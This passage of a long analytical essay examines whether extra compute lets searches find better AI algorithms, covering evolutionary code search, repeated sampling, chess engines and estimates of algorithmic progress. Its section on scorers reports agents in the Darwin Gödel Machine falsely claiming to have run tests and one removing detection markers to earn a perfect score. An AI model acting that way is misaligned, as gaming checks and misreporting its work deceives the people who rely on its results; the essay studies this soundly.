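Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company report from May, reports larger gains for some outside users. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved its quality. The software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast. Google DeepMind doesn't give the number of candidates or the compute used, so we can't calculate returns to compute from these cases. The gains may be larger than Gemini's because fewer engineers had already optimized the code. Making a known kind of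 model train faster is also much easier than finding a new way to learn.

### What ten times as many samples buys

The simplest way to use more compute in a search is to ask a language model for more answers and keep any that pass a test. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, kept improving up to a million samples per problem. It then reports the effect of taking more samples on several other tasks.

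One was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in software. An open model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Brown and colleagues fit such results with a formula:

share solved = exp(−a × n^−b)

Here n is the number of attempts per problem. The two measured shares give a = 1.84 and b = 0.21, which we can use to calculate the rest of the curve.

| Attempts per problem | Share solved | Source |
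|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | Measured |
| 10 | 32% | Formula |
| 100 | 50% | Formula |
| 250 | 56% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 65% | Extrapolation |
| 10,000 | 76% | Extrapolation |

As a check, the formula predicts 27% for five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured about 30%. Making ten times as many attempts adds about 16 percentage points at first and less later. The two extrapolated figures are much less certain. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem fit many different curves beyond that number, however many problems the test includes.

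The curve flattens because the problems differ in difficulty. If a model has a fixed chance of solving a problem, its chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But the easy problems are soon solved, and the rest need far more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that a set with enough very hard problems produces the slow, regular improvement that Brown and colleagues found.

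AGI is a single target, so the curve for a single problem is the better guide. For example, FunSearch found its record cap set in 4 of 140 runs, or about 3%. At that rate, ten runs would find it at least once 25% of the time, and a hundred runs 94% of the time. If researchers ran ten at a time instead of one, they would need about 4 batches on average instead of 35. So k, the factor by which ten times the compute cuts the effort, is about 9. With only four successes, the true rate could easily be 1% or 7%, but k would still be between 7 and 10.

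This is close to the best that repeated independent attempts can do, and higher than the value of about 5 from AutoML-Zero. The result can be worse if the attempts are not independent or have no chance of success. Attempts from the same model tend to resemble each other, so a hundred may cover fewer ideas than the calculation assumes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) discusses both cases and concludes that no number of samples can solve a problem outside the model's reach.

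Brown and colleagues found an example of such a limit. A small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none with 10,000 attempts. In the formula (C / c) × d × g, the chance that one attempt succeeds is d × g, the density times the quality of guidance. Nobody knows this chance for AGI, and until a search succeeds, we can't tell from its results whether the chance is one in a trillion or zero.

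### How much the loop adds to the model

The language model may be responsible for much of the success that most reports of these systems credit to the evolutionary loop. Researchers test this by comparing the loop with asking the model for new programs from the task description alone. They usually give both methods the same number of candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unfair because the loop uses about six times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per candidate. The model has to read earlier programs before it writes a new one.

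Oved and colleagues replayed 600 recorded runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and gave fresh sampling the same number of tokens. In 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, the evolutionary system's best score was at most 5% higher than fresh sampling's, and in one of these it was slightly lower. It was 23% to 28% higher in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. On that problem, editing a good program kept improving the score.

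Even a 5% difference can matter in this field. AlphaEvolve's record for packing circles into a square beat the old one by less than 0.1%. The evolutionary systems were still improving when the comparison ended, while fresh sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of fresh samples raised the best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods by their cost in dollars. With $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, fresh sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four. A method that showed the model some earlier working programs, without favouring the best, did so on six. This second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) reply in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* that these simple methods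 don't consistently beat both systems in any of the areas tested. Their own method is nearly as simple, since it repeatedly asks the model to edit the best program so far. Another simple system, described in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

Human preparation made a larger difference than the choice of method. In one of the nine problems, where the aim is to minimize a certain number, AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. This supports Legg's idea that larger spaces contain better algorithms, but people found the larger space, and searching it needed no extra money. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts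 who used AlphaEvolve worked for months on the goals and scorers that would guide it to valid solutions.

The searches also waste a lot of compute. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. The researchers also took 15 programs for mathematical problems from partway through a run and tuned their settings with a standard method, using only 24 tests each. In 13 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program of the whole run.

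They also tested whether the searches' breakthroughs were repeatable by giving a model the same prompt ten times for each of 36 breakthroughs. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. So luck explains part of the best scores, but not all of the improvement.

### Searches for better AI designs and agents

Some researchers have applied the same kind of loop to AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent consists of a fixed language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, an agent from a growing archive edits its own program, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%.

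The gains carried over to other language models, which makes it less likely that the search had only exploited one model's quirks. However, the search found changes such as better editing tools and making several attempts before choosing among them. These changes made better use of a model that people had already trained, but did not change its learning algorithm.

ASI-Arch, which Liu, Nan and colleagues describe in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), comes closer to what Legg had in mind. Language models proposed new versions of attention, the mechanism with which a language model relates the words in a text, wrote the code and analysed the results. In 1,773 experiments that took 20,000 GPU-hours, the system found 106 designs that Liu and colleagues count as better than the best existing ones of the same type. That is about one such design for every 17 experiments,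 or every 190 GPU-hours.

Liu and colleagues also found that the number of successes grew in proportion to compute, and called this a scaling law for scientific discovery. The formula (C / c) × d × g gives a steady success rate when density and guidance stay the same. With ten times the compute, the search finds ten times as many designs that clear a fixed bar, but this count doesn't measure how much better the best design gets. The tests used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. As in neural architecture search, the ranking of the designs may change with longer training or larger models.

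Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to solve a problem. The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on a short mathematics exam, measured only three times. On a new exam, every chosen scaffold did worse than asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer. When they ran the tests ten times, there was no longer a clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from fresh sampling. The searches had largely selected scaffolds that scored well by luck, and testing more candidates would have created more chances for a lucky score.

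### The discoveries of autumn 2026

The searches described so far mostly made small improvements on problems with a numerical score. In autumn 2026, AI models solved much harder problems, with less visible searching. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

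Two results from the following month are algorithms. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) relays their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers checked, simplified and clarified its work. On 24 November, OpenAI released an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts had regarded finding such an algorithm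 as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

These successes must have depended on extremely strong guidance, however long the model worked. Even with the largest budgets, blind search can find only strings of seven or eight characters, and a new algorithm with its proof is thousands of times longer. The number of prompts doesn't show how broadly the model searched, because a model can try many approaches and drop the ones that fail while reasoning about a single prompt.

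The model in OpenAI's October release tried thousands of problems and could fail on most of them. Someone who needs the answer to one particular problem doesn't have that freedom. But there may be many routes to AGI, and a developer needs only one to work.

These results weaken the objection that language models can only recombine answers they have seen. Nobody had written down an answer to these open problems, so the models had to produce something new. But they could still learn from decades of papers on each problem, including the methods that had failed.

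### Where the guidance comes from

One reading of this evidence strongly supports Legg. Developers use compute to train a model, which then reduces the compute that every later search needs. According to the FunSearch supplement, producing and testing two million programs with StarCoder, an open model, would use about 0.5% of the energy used to train it. Training therefore used about as much energy as 200 such searches, and any number of searches can reuse the model.

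Stronger models also need fewer samples to solve a given share of problems. Brown and colleagues found this when they plotted the share solved against the number of samples for models of the same family, whose curves had similar shapes. Using a better model thus has much the same effect as drawing more samples, so compute used for training raises the quality of guidance, g.

On the other reading, the guidance comes from human writing. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for the rule behind 200 labelled examples, and it often found the exact rule. In one task, where the labels marked prime numbers, the model began with simple patterns in the digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method that mathematicians published decades ago. The model had recognized where a known algorithm applied. If guidance always works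 like this, we can infer little from its success about how hard the same algorithms would be to find from scratch.

The Pythia models' failure supports this reading. The largest had 12 billion parameters and solved no contest problems, while Gemma-2B solved some with about two billion. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. The comparison is rough because the two families differ in other ways, but it suggests that making a model larger can't make up for text missing from its training.

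Both readings can be true. Text is useless to a search until someone uses compute to train a model on it, and without the text the same compute would run something like AutoML-Zero. The first reading matters more for a forecast of AGI, because developers already have the text and don't need to search from scratch. The second matters for extrapolation, because ten times the compute doesn't come with ten times as much human writing. Guidance may therefore improve more slowly in future than it did while developers were still adding new text. Models can also learn from problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as proofs and programs, and the shortage of new text will matter less if this can replace much of it.

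### When the search learns to beat the scorer

A search finds whatever its scorer rewards, and more compute makes it better at finding mistakes in the scorer. In one task studied by Oved and colleagues, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions. The search's best program scored five times as high as the best one from fresh sampling, but it had scheduled only three of the transactions, and the scorer accepted the result. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this trick. When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the search's advantage over fresh sampling shrank from a factor of five to 2%. On another task, a program got a good score by supplying its own false figures for the cost of sending data.

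This gets worse for difficult targets because real successes are rarer. Suppose one candidate in a billion is a real success, and the scorer wrongly accepts one in a million. The search will then find about a thousand false winners for every real one. With ten times the compute, it finds ten times as many of each, so the ratio stays the same. Extra compute is useful only if people can check the winners with a better test, and that test must wrongly accept fewer than one candidate in a billion to leave mostly real successes.

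Brown and colleagues measured the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute when no reliable check is available. They raised the number of samples on a set of mathematics questions from 100 to 10,000. The share of questions with at least one right sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or a model trained to judge answers chose the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

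Separate tests often reveal how much of a gain was false. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for contest problems on hidden test cases. Two of the four systems produced programs that did worse on the hidden cases for at least 30% of the problems scored. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its hidden score fell by 1,610 rating points.

An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to change the scorer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine claimed to have run tests they had never run. They added markers to detect these false claims and used them to score the agents. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

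The mathematical discoveries of 2026 largely avoid the problem because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with formal proofs, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. A search for AGI would have to rely on tests of ability, which are much easier to fool than a proof checker, and its best candidates would be the most capable of fooling them.

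## Estimating what is gained when less efficient algorithms are acceptable

Automated searches mainly test the first of Legg's two effects, that more compute allows a wider search. The second effect is that less efficient algorithms become acceptable, so more candidates count as successes, but slow programs take more compute to test. Accepting them helps a search with a fixed amount of compute only if it increases the share of candidates that work by a larger factor than it increases the compute needed per test. Nobody knows whether this is true of AGI. In language models, most of the measured gains from better algorithms seem to come from two changes that help far more at large scale, so extra compute also affects which algorithms are worth finding.

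### More solutions but fewer tests

Let S(b) be the set of programs that reach the goal using at most b FLOP. A program that needs 10^18 FLOP also fits within a limit of 10^19, so everything in S(10^18) is also in S(10^19). Raising the limit never removes a solution and may add new ones, so the density of solutions stays the same or rises.

Now suppose that testing a candidate means running it up to the limit, c. For a blind search with a total budget of B, the formula for expected successes becomes:

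(B / c) × d(c)

Here d(c) is the density of solutions at that limit. Multiplying c by ten divides the number of tests by ten, so it helps only if the density rises more than tenfold. The table illustrates this with invented densities and a budget of 10^24 FLOP.

| Illustration | Limit per test | Tests | Solutions per million programs | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10^18 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
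| Density rises fivefold | 10^19 FLOP | 100,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Density rises fiftyfold | 10^19 FLOP | 100,000 | 50 | 5 |

A searcher who doesn't know which case applies can spend half the budget at each limit. This gives 0.75 expected successes in the bad case and 3 in the good one, always at least half as many as the better choice would have given.

Suppose that, in every million possible programs, one would be AGI on today's machines and nine more would be AGI on machines a thousand times faster. With a thousand times the compute, people could run each candidate a thousand times longer and so accept less efficient algorithms, which would make each test ten times as likely to succeed. If the space of programs is large enough, they could instead test a thousand times as many candidates with the original amount of compute for each, and expect to find a hundred times as many AGI programs as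 they would by running each candidate longer.

Looser efficiency matters most when no program works within the current limit, because no number of tests will help until the limit rises.

Considering less efficient algorithms also slows the search less when researchers, rather than computers, are the bottleneck. If a team can think of only a hundred designs a year and has compute to spare, it can give each design ten times as much without testing fewer of them. And if a small test reliably predicts how a design will perform at full size, the team has to run only the best design at full size, so it can accept a very expensive AGI without paying for very expensive tests.

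### Whether wasteful programs are easier to find

Less efficient algorithms are probably easier to find because they are often simpler. A program that solves the travelling salesman problem by trying every route takes only a few lines, while programs that handle thousands of cities are far more elaborate. People often write a slow version first and then add complications to make it faster. AIXItl is the extreme case, since Hutter could specify it completely but nobody could ever run it.

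The best-known argument from history is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field had spent years encoding expert knowledge, and simpler methods overtook their systems once computers were fast enough.

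This supports Legg, but Sutton chose the examples after the winners were known. To estimate the density of successful methods, we would also need to count the simple, compute-intensive ones that failed, which his list leaves out. The essay also doesn't show that algorithms matter little. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) summarizes it as claiming that growth in computation matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less, but better algorithms have improved chess programs by much more than that.

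In chess, a less efficient solution came first. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special-purpose chips and algorithms that were simple by today's standards. Hippke later slowed down a modern program, Stockfish 8, and found that a desktop computer from 1994 would have been enough for it to play at Kasparov's level. So the more efficient program could have run three years before Deep Blue's victory, but nobody had written it yet.

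The order of events isn't conclusive, because later programmers had both more time and better computers for testing their ideas. Stockfish's developers still ask volunteers to lend processor time to help improve it. Finding an efficient program may use some of the compute that the program saves when it runs.

### Old and new chess programs

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a way to separate three causes of progress in chess programs: faster computers, software that is better at any speed, and software adapted to faster computers. The proposal uses two kinds of match between an old program and a new one. In the first, both run on the old program's hardware, and the new program gets less and less computing power until the two are equal. In the second, both run on modern hardware, and the old program gets more and more computing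 power until it catches up. If the new program's advantage is much larger on modern hardware, much of the improvement is adaptation to faster computers.

Hippke's test of Stockfish 8 is close to the first kind of match. It found that the advantage of modern algorithms was equivalent to at most two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on even older machines, because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm.

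In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster. The software therefore improved by five doublings and the hardware by three. Hippke, who used only fast games, estimated that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

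Over longer periods, extra hardware may not be enough for an old program to match a new one. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) describes a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish. Both ran on 2020 hardware, and Fruit lost badly despite having a thousand times as much time to compute its moves.

Extra thinking time helps less and less. In the thread under Christiano's post, Hippke says that doubling the compute adds about 300 points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, when the computer is very slow. It adds about 70 points at the speeds programs normally use, and about 30 after roughly ten doublings. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) similarly finds that steady gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration required exponential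 growth in compute. Computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields.

We can use these ratings to illustrate when accepting less efficient programs makes the search easier. At 70 points per doubling, ten times the compute adds about 230 points, so programs that used to fall 230 points short now reach the goal. Suppose programs become ten times rarer with every 100 points of strength. The density of successes then rises about 200-fold, far more than the tenfold increase in compute. If they become ten times rarer only every 400 points, the density rises less than fourfold, which doesn't make up for the extra compute. Even in the first case, the advantage disappears if a doubling adds only 30 points, because ten times the compute then adds about 100 points and raises the density only about tenfold. Nobody has measured how quickly chess programs become rarer as strength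 increases, let alone candidates for AGI.

A program can also take far more compute to create than to use. A commenter replying to Christiano gives the example of KataGo, a Go program that reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while barely searching ahead. Older programs couldn't reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. The commenter attributes most of the improvement to neural networks, which new hardware had made practical to train. In such cases, developers need enough compute for training, and counting only what the finished program uses would leave out most of the total.

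### Retraining old language models

Language models are a more relevant test than chess programs because they are much closer to AGI. Researchers usually measure progress in training algorithms by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. By this measure, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from by retraining old and new designs under the same conditions.

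Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They replaced its modern parts one at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to predict text equally well.

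Every gain was small. The largest came from changing how and where the network rescales its internal signals, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a new way of representing word positions by a factor of 1.44. Different learning rate schedules made almost no difference.

The gains also didn't multiply as researchers usually assume. If they had, four of the modern parts would together have made the Transformer 3.55 times as efficient, but they actually made it 1.33 times as efficient. Parts designed for one system may work badly in another, so replacing a single part makes it look more important than it is.

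Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at a range of sizes. One was a modern Transformer, another a Transformer with several parts returned to their 2017 form, and the third an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and no model can reduce it below a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. For each design, the loss above this floor followed a power law:

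loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a larger α means the model improves faster as compute grows. The modern Transformer had an α of 0.093 and the older one 0.089, so five years of refinements hardly changed α. The LSTM's α was only 0.067.

This difference in slope makes the Transformer's advantage grow with scale. To match an LSTM trained with C FLOP, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was 77 times as efficient at the scale of training in 2017.

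Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of one other change, Chinchilla scaling, also depended on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text by the same proportion, a rule named after one of their models. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate that the benefit was small at first and grew once training runs became large.

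The table shows their estimate of the total gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% | Yes |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% | Yes |
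| All other changes studied | 2.6 times | 12% | Assumed not to |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% | |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain. With only 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together would have made training about 20 times as efficient, which is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would have brought over ten years.

The total is much less certain than the share. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so estimating the gain at the 2023 scale means extending the lines by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the lines still pass through the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain throughout that range. A more serious possibility is that the LSTMs were poorly tuned, since researchers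 have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

### When extra compute changes which algorithm is better

Gundlach and colleagues' results don't quite fit Legg's idea that more compute makes less efficient algorithms acceptable. At large scale, the Transformer uses compute far better than the LSTM does, so it isn't a wasteful algorithm that more compute has made practical. But its advantage is small on a small computer. If the fitted lines continued straight below the tested range, they would cross at about 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM would be the better choice for people with less compute than that.

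A search that uses small tests can reject the algorithm that would perform best at full size. Chinchilla scaling is an example of how long this kind of improvement can go unnoticed. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake in Kaplan's rule survived until 2022 partly because it mattered little until training runs became huge. Finding the mistake also took many large training runs.

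Extra compute can make such algorithms easier to recognize. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical world where nobody had discovered the Transformer. With today's compute, even a terrible first version might be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly miss it. At a small scale, a new design has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a minor mistake can hide its advantage. In the formula (C / c) × d × g, raising c reduces the number of tests but makes each one more informative, and it can also increase the number of algorithms that count as improvements.

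Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each word, may also fit this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design doubles efficiency at every scale, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ, with one giving a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at only 10^20.

Some methods become less useful at scale. Filtering out low-quality text helps a small model, but according to a paper cited by Forethought, not filtering at all works best with enough compute. A developer who chose methods only by small-scale tests would keep the filter and might never try the larger mixture of experts.

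This evidence supports the idea that more compute leads to better algorithms, but it doesn't give a rate. Most of the measured effect comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers, so we can't tell how many other such changes we would find at 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP, or whether any of them would lead to AGI.

### How much of recent progress came from compute

Gundlach and colleagues studied a period that included the switch from LSTMs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied the period after that switch. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers a wide range of academic subjects. They then used a regression to divide the differences in score between compute, progress shared by all developers,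 each developer's own methods (the "secret sauce") and factors specific to each model.

For the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Between the first and last parts of the period, the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The top score rose less than it would have from compute alone, because GPT-4.5, the last top model, was less efficient than OpenAI's other models.

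The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. It relies on an outside estimate of about 4×10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly eight times the largest run in Epoch AI's database. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that run, compute grew about 630-fold. With the regression otherwise unchanged, that smaller increase would still explain most of the rise in the top score. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from outside estimates, and compute remained the main factor.

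Algorithms mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest 15% score fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within a company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

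So progress in the best models came mostly from more compute, while better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach an existing ability. Legg's argument is about reaching a new ability for the first time, so the result for the best models is more relevant. However, Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added the ten they had data for, compute explained less of the progress in the best models, though still more than any other factor.

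The regression also can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of algorithms that need it. By 2022 developers had long since switched to Transformers. If a Transformer gains more from extra compute than an LSTM would, the regression counts the whole gain as an effect of compute. Ho and colleagues' estimate started in the LSTM era, so it counted the same advantage as algorithmic progress. The two results therefore disagree more about whether to credit compute or algorithms than about what happened.

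### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Forecasters often use a single figure for algorithmic progress, such as a threefold gain each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, collects estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the methods and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025.

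| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of notable models | Retrained designs and extrapolation, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | The same changes without growth in compute | About 1.3 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | About 3.4 times |
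| Patel and Han | Methods and text together, up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 times |
| Ho's best guess | All training, including the stages after a model learns from text | 10 times, probably between 2 and 50 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale, as the two rows for Gundlach and colleagues show. The choice of baseline algorithm can matter even more. They consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models that all use the same algorithm. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% each year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the annual progress measured against that baseline is zero.

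Estimates also differ in whether they include better data. With 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found that better text collections made training 12 times as efficient over six years, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models. They also argue that work on model design helped mainly by making it possible to use large amounts of compute, for instance by keeping long training runs stable. Comparisons between small models don't measure that benefit.

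The statistics are another source of error. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Ho concedes that the 2024 study treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time. A critic calculated that, as a result, the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

Byrnes points out that some estimates of about threefold improvement a year refer to the cost of training a model and others to the cost of using one. The cost of use can fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, but someone has to build the large ones first. As a rough check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent model that matches it and cost $73 to train. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold reduction came from a factor of 6 in hardware prices, 5 in learning algorithms, 2.5 in engineering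 and 8 in better data. On these guesses, learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year.

Forecasters who combine an estimated rate of algorithmic progress with growth in compute can count the same gain twice. Measurements of how Transformers improve with compute already include their advantage over LSTMs. A forecaster who starts from those measurements and then adds a rate of progress calculated relative to LSTMs counts that advantage again.

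## Measuring how much AI research depends on compute for experiments

Automated searches are recent, and people found most of today's AI algorithms by having ideas and testing them. In the formula (C / c) × d × g, these researchers provide the guidance, g, while compute limits how many ideas they can test. Half of the innovations behind two leading language models took very little compute to develop, judging by the papers that introduced them. But AI companies spend several times as much on experiments and other preparation as on the final training of the models they release. Economists have estimated how well researchers could manage without that compute, but their results conflict.

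More compute lets a team test more ideas at once and at a larger scale, which matters because some algorithms show their advantage only in big models. It can also shorten each experiment, which helps when each one depends on the last. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. A team that had to learn from such runs one after another would get two to four results a year, however many people it employed.

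### Why software and hardware improved at similar rates

The first clue comes from the history of computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) compared software and hardware progress in logic puzzles, board games, factoring, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Chess programs, for example, improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and faster computers seem to explain about half of the improvement.

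In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Robin Hanson found this match puzzling because huge companies develop chips through large, coordinated research programmes, while many small groups develop algorithms by watching and copying each other. His favoured explanation was that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. Better hardware lets them test more ideas, some of which are improvements. This is Legg's first effect, with people doing the searching.

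Processors had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another, but computers were still gaining processors that worked in parallel. The theory therefore predicts that algorithms that can run in parallel will keep improving quickly, while progress on other algorithms will slow. The later success of neural networks, which suit parallel chips, fits this prediction. However, researchers and money also moved to neural networks, so hardware may not fully explain their success.

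Hanson later added that people might already have known the better algorithms and been waiting for machines big enough to run them. In that case, better hardware would let people use better algorithms without helping anyone find new ones.

The match may instead come from the choice of examples. Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been unusually fast. In competitions for solving logic puzzles, programs improved by 5% to 15% a year, but surveys that chose their problems in retrospect showed much faster progress. One of Hanson's examples, a planning problem that computers learned to solve 43 million times faster in 15 years, also came from a retrospective account.

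Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of many kinds of algorithm, which found that nearly half had hardly improved on large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Researchers in all these areas could buy the same computers, so better hardware can't be enough by itself to improve an algorithm. Some of the algorithms that didn't improve may already have been close to the best possible, which would leave little for extra experiments to find.

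The number of programmers in the United States also grew about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014. Extra people could have produced many of the gains in software, so the similar growth rates of hardware and software are weak evidence that hardware produced those gains.

### What published innovations cost

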